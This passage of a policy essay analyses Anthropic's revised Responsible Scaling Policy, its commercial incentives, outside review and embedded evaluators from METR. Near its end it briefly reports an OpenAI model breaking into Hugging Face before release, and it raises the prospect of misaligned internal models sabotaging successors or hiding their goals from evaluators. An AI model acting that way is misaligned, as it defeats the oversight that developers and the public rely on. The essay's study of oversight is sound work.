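| Anthropic's safeguards fall short | Temporary measures, withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | A published assessment of the risk, and of whether the benefits justify it |
| Rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic has not promised to meet the industry recommendations |
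| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | The usual rules | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| AI could dramatically speed up AI progress | Security against theft by states, at minimum | The same kind of security, as a recommendation for the industry |

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. It also began publishing regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls "not hard commitments". The policy has kept changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

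In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. GovAI says the company had previously used dramatic acceleration to measure whether it had reached the highest research threshold in the old policy. If version 2.2 had still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to secure its models against theft by states, restrict them or invoke the footnote. This isn't certain, because the company based its announcement partly on models it had not yet built.

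### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic said three problems had combined: its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the most capable models were very hard for one company to achieve alone.

Biology was one example of the ambiguity Anthropic described. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also unclear, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments to act, but uncertain results made a weak case. On security, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found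 protection against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He credited the old policy with the company's strong filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. But he argued that a rigid promise can also draw staff away from more useful work. For instance, he worried that protecting model weights had taken effort away from duller improvements to everyday security. He compared the new goals to a runner trying for a personal best, which he thought more motivating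 than trying for a world record.

### Whether Anthropic meant the promise

Anthropic did accept some of the burdens of its old policy. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, even though it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This suggests that its leaders meant to follow the rule, at least when the burden was manageable. They never had to choose between breaking the rule and pausing for a long time, so nobody knows which they would have chosen.

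Many people thought the promise was firmer than its footnote made it. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had told him that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, but he accepted that the impression was easy to form and that Anthropic was responsible for it. GovAI thinks the company failed to correct that impression. People may have been misled even if nobody lied, since employees could have sincerely believed the promise was stronger than its text.

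Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new approach in February 2025. Anthropic published revised versions of the old policy in March and May of that year, and still called it a commitment not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The executives who approved those versions were sincere if they intended to keep the commitment, even though an adviser working mainly on the policy wanted to replace it. If they already agreed with him, they were repeating a promise they expected to drop. Messages from those months could show which is true. Karnofsky's opinions are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended in 2023 because, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he was not at the company when it made the commitments.

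His year of lobbying helps answer a different suspicion, that Anthropic invented its reasons shortly before selling shares. The company stuck to those reasons afterwards. In June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), it called for a way to slow or pause AI if systems began improving themselves too fast for society to manage, and repeated that slowing down alone could backfire.

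In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, calls this the company's first major public decision about a model release since its shares began trading. The delay is consistent with Anthropic's earlier argument, which was against promising in advance to stop for as long as necessary, since that might mean years. But it does show that Anthropic could stop alone for a short time, so the company could have promised at least that much.

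### Whether incentives shaped the revision

The revision was commercially convenient. About nine months before Anthropic went public, it removed an obligation that might have stopped the company from training models. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. One reader was astonished that people discussed the change at such length without mentioning how much Karnofsky and Dario Amodei stood to gain.

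Some earlier revisions had also made the policy easier to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a specific safety margin in its tests with a more general requirement. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with regular access to model weights. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, since an attacker was more likely to get past the filters than to steal the weights. Outsiders can judge that argument, and the timing is a good reason to look at it closely.

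Although the largest change loosened the policy, others added work for the company. Anthropic introduced capability thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for helping state weapons programmes in 2025. Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI systems to the list of dangers and extended risk reporting to some models that the public can't use.

Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, which Karnofsky thought would bring the public little benefit. He described feeling an "enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

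His account of the pressure is embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes it more credible, but it also supports his case for changing the rules. His belief that the pressure never led to a bad decision is much weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of their own bias. Anthropic could respond to the pressure he describes by reducing what it stands to lose from an unwelcome finding, or by letting someone else make the finding. Version 3.0 mainly does the first.

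An unbiased reviser might still have dropped the promise to pause. GovAI's researchers were rather negative about the revision at first but came to agree with much of Anthropic's reasoning, so it can persuade people outside the company. But someone trying to keep as much restraint as possible would probably have added other commitments. GovAI suggests setting a minimum level of staff or money for the Roadmap's goals and requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain level of capability, neither of which would have burdened the company much.

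Karnofsky also had a private document on when he thought Anthropic should pause alone, but he was not confident enough in any such conditions to turn them into a commitment. He could have published them as a tentative view, which would have let outsiders check later whether the company's position changed only when a pause became expensive. He also conceded that the new policy should ideally have required outside review at a lower level of capability, and explained that the drafters had spent their limited time on other things. The drafters' own interests may have influenced that choice.

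### Whether the old rule would have worked

Whether a company makes the world safer by stopping alone depends largely on how others respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if every company continues. If Anthropic stops and nobody follows, the risk rises to 21%, because the world loses more from its absence at the frontier than it gains from having fewer dangerous models. If the pause persuades governments to slow everyone down, the risk falls to 10%. With *p* as the probability that governments respond in this way, the expected risk after a pause is

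21(1 − p) + 10p = 21 − 11p

per cent. This is below 20% if *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic paused in the political climate of early 2026, it would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He added that the leading company can most credibly propose that everyone slow down, so Anthropic might make a general slowdown less likely by falling behind. GovAI thought a pause could have been a credible warning and might have spurred governments to act. People also disagree about the 21%. Someone who thinks Anthropic's models add more danger than its influence removes would want it to stop even if no other company followed.

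The old rule had weaknesses that good faith could not have fixed. Anthropic had promised to meet higher safety levels that it had mostly not defined. The footnote would also have given the company a reason to argue that it contributed little to the risk. GovAI compares three choices: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and using the footnote, or dropping it openly and adding other measures. It prefers the last. But its researchers already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and someone who wanted the company to stop would say that the policy was meant to make it pause even when doing so hurt it.

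Version 3.0 relies more on candour, which reduces risk only if people act on what they learn. Suppose a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the risk is 10% if the company doesn't admit it. Under a strict rule, an admission forces the company to stop and cuts the risk to 2%, but because stopping is so costly, the company admits the problem only half the time. Under a reporting rule, it admits the problem 90% of the time, but the publicity and extra safeguards cut the risk only to 7%. The expected risks are

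Strict rule: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 10) = 6%

Reporting rule: (0.9 × 7) + (0.1 × 10) = 7.3%

Here the strict rule is better even though it discourages honesty. If the company would admit the problem only a quarter of the time, the strict rule would leave an 8% risk, and the reporting rule would be better. Nobody has measured these rates, but Karnofsky's argument about pressure depends on them.

Under the new system, Anthropic finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It built an automated tool for finding ways round its filters against biological weapons, and compared the results with those from its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report such weaknesses. This is useful progress, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had met it.

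Outside review has also gone further than the policy requires. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if a report covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the report's redactions keep readers from judging the risk. It nevertheless gave METR access to material about its first Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of the report. METR could then tell the public that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But Anthropic doesn't have to stop or change anything after a critical review, so the review reduces risk only if the company, a government or the public responds.

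### Matching remedies to failings

A person could consistently believe that Anthropic's leaders meant the original promise, that commercial pressure influenced how they revised it, and that the old rule would not have worked. That person would have little reason to demand punishment for lying, but good reason to want outsiders involved in the next revision.

| Failing | Remedies | What can still go wrong |
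|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Liability for false statements, protection for whistleblowers, checks on what the company actually does | Honest executives misjudge the danger, or an honestly described plan fails |
| Bias | Outside evaluators, thresholds fixed in advance, decisions by people without a stake | The company hides evidence, or nobody has a test that can reveal the danger |
| Inadequacy | Better safety methods, or not building the system | The company lies about using the methods, or persuades itself that they work |

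Anthropic already has some protection for whistleblowers. Under version 3.0, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns. It also shows unredacted Risk Reports to many employees, who could notice if the public version was misleading. These measures make it harder to lie, but they do much less about motivated reasoning, because employees who all sincerely share a convenient belief have no deception to report.

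Fixing thresholds in advance leaves less room for bias, but Anthropic's experience with biology shows that a company can set a threshold years ahead and still have no test for whether a model has crossed it. Disclosing a conflict of interest is no substitute for such measures, since disclosure made advice worse in some experiments.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them, and in October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. METR sent six people, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

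The main argument for this access is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so long before release. A misaligned model used only by the company's staff might also sabotage its successor, and that danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but readers can check the argument against the Hugging Face case.

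Evaluators with this access can deal with insincerity fairly well, because they can see whether the company does what it says, talk to staff, and report incidents.

External reviewers can help with bias if they are independent. Under version 3.0, the people who carry out a formal external review may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Version 3.0 does not exclude reviewers who are friends with Anthropic employees or share an office with them. The experiments with hired agents suggest that such loyalties can affect judgment even when nobody's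 pay depends on the answer.

Money may also become a problem. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to want AI to seem safe. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

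Boero reports that Anthropic can redact confidential information but cannot veto METR's conclusions. For its November assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. This makes concealment harder, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have government backing. METR can warn the public about a dangerous model, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether to release it, and if they are biased, they may reject the warning in good faith. Amodei has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would stop companies from removing them but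 would not by itself give the evaluators power to block a model.

Access doesn't make a plan adequate either. If nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its goals, an evaluator with access doesn't have one. The evaluator can honestly report that the evidence is inconclusive, but the danger remains until someone finds a better method or decides not to build the model.

### Compulsory audits and not building

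A new Illinois law imposes a requirement that companies can't withdraw. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A compulsory audit makes it riskier for a company to lie about its practices, because someone else will look at the records. But if an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass. For example, an auditor might have found that version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required the company to pause, but could find it compliant under version 3.0 because it had published its Risk Report on time.

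If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditors may favour their clients. If Anthropic keeps developing AI twice as fast as before, the year between audits will cover about two years of progress at the old pace.

Some people think only a much longer stop would be adequate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate one. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

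A general pause would protect people from an inadequate safety plan even if the executives behind it were dishonest or biased. Inspectors would still have to verify that every company had stopped. Someone would also have to decide when it was safe to start again, under the kind of pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic.
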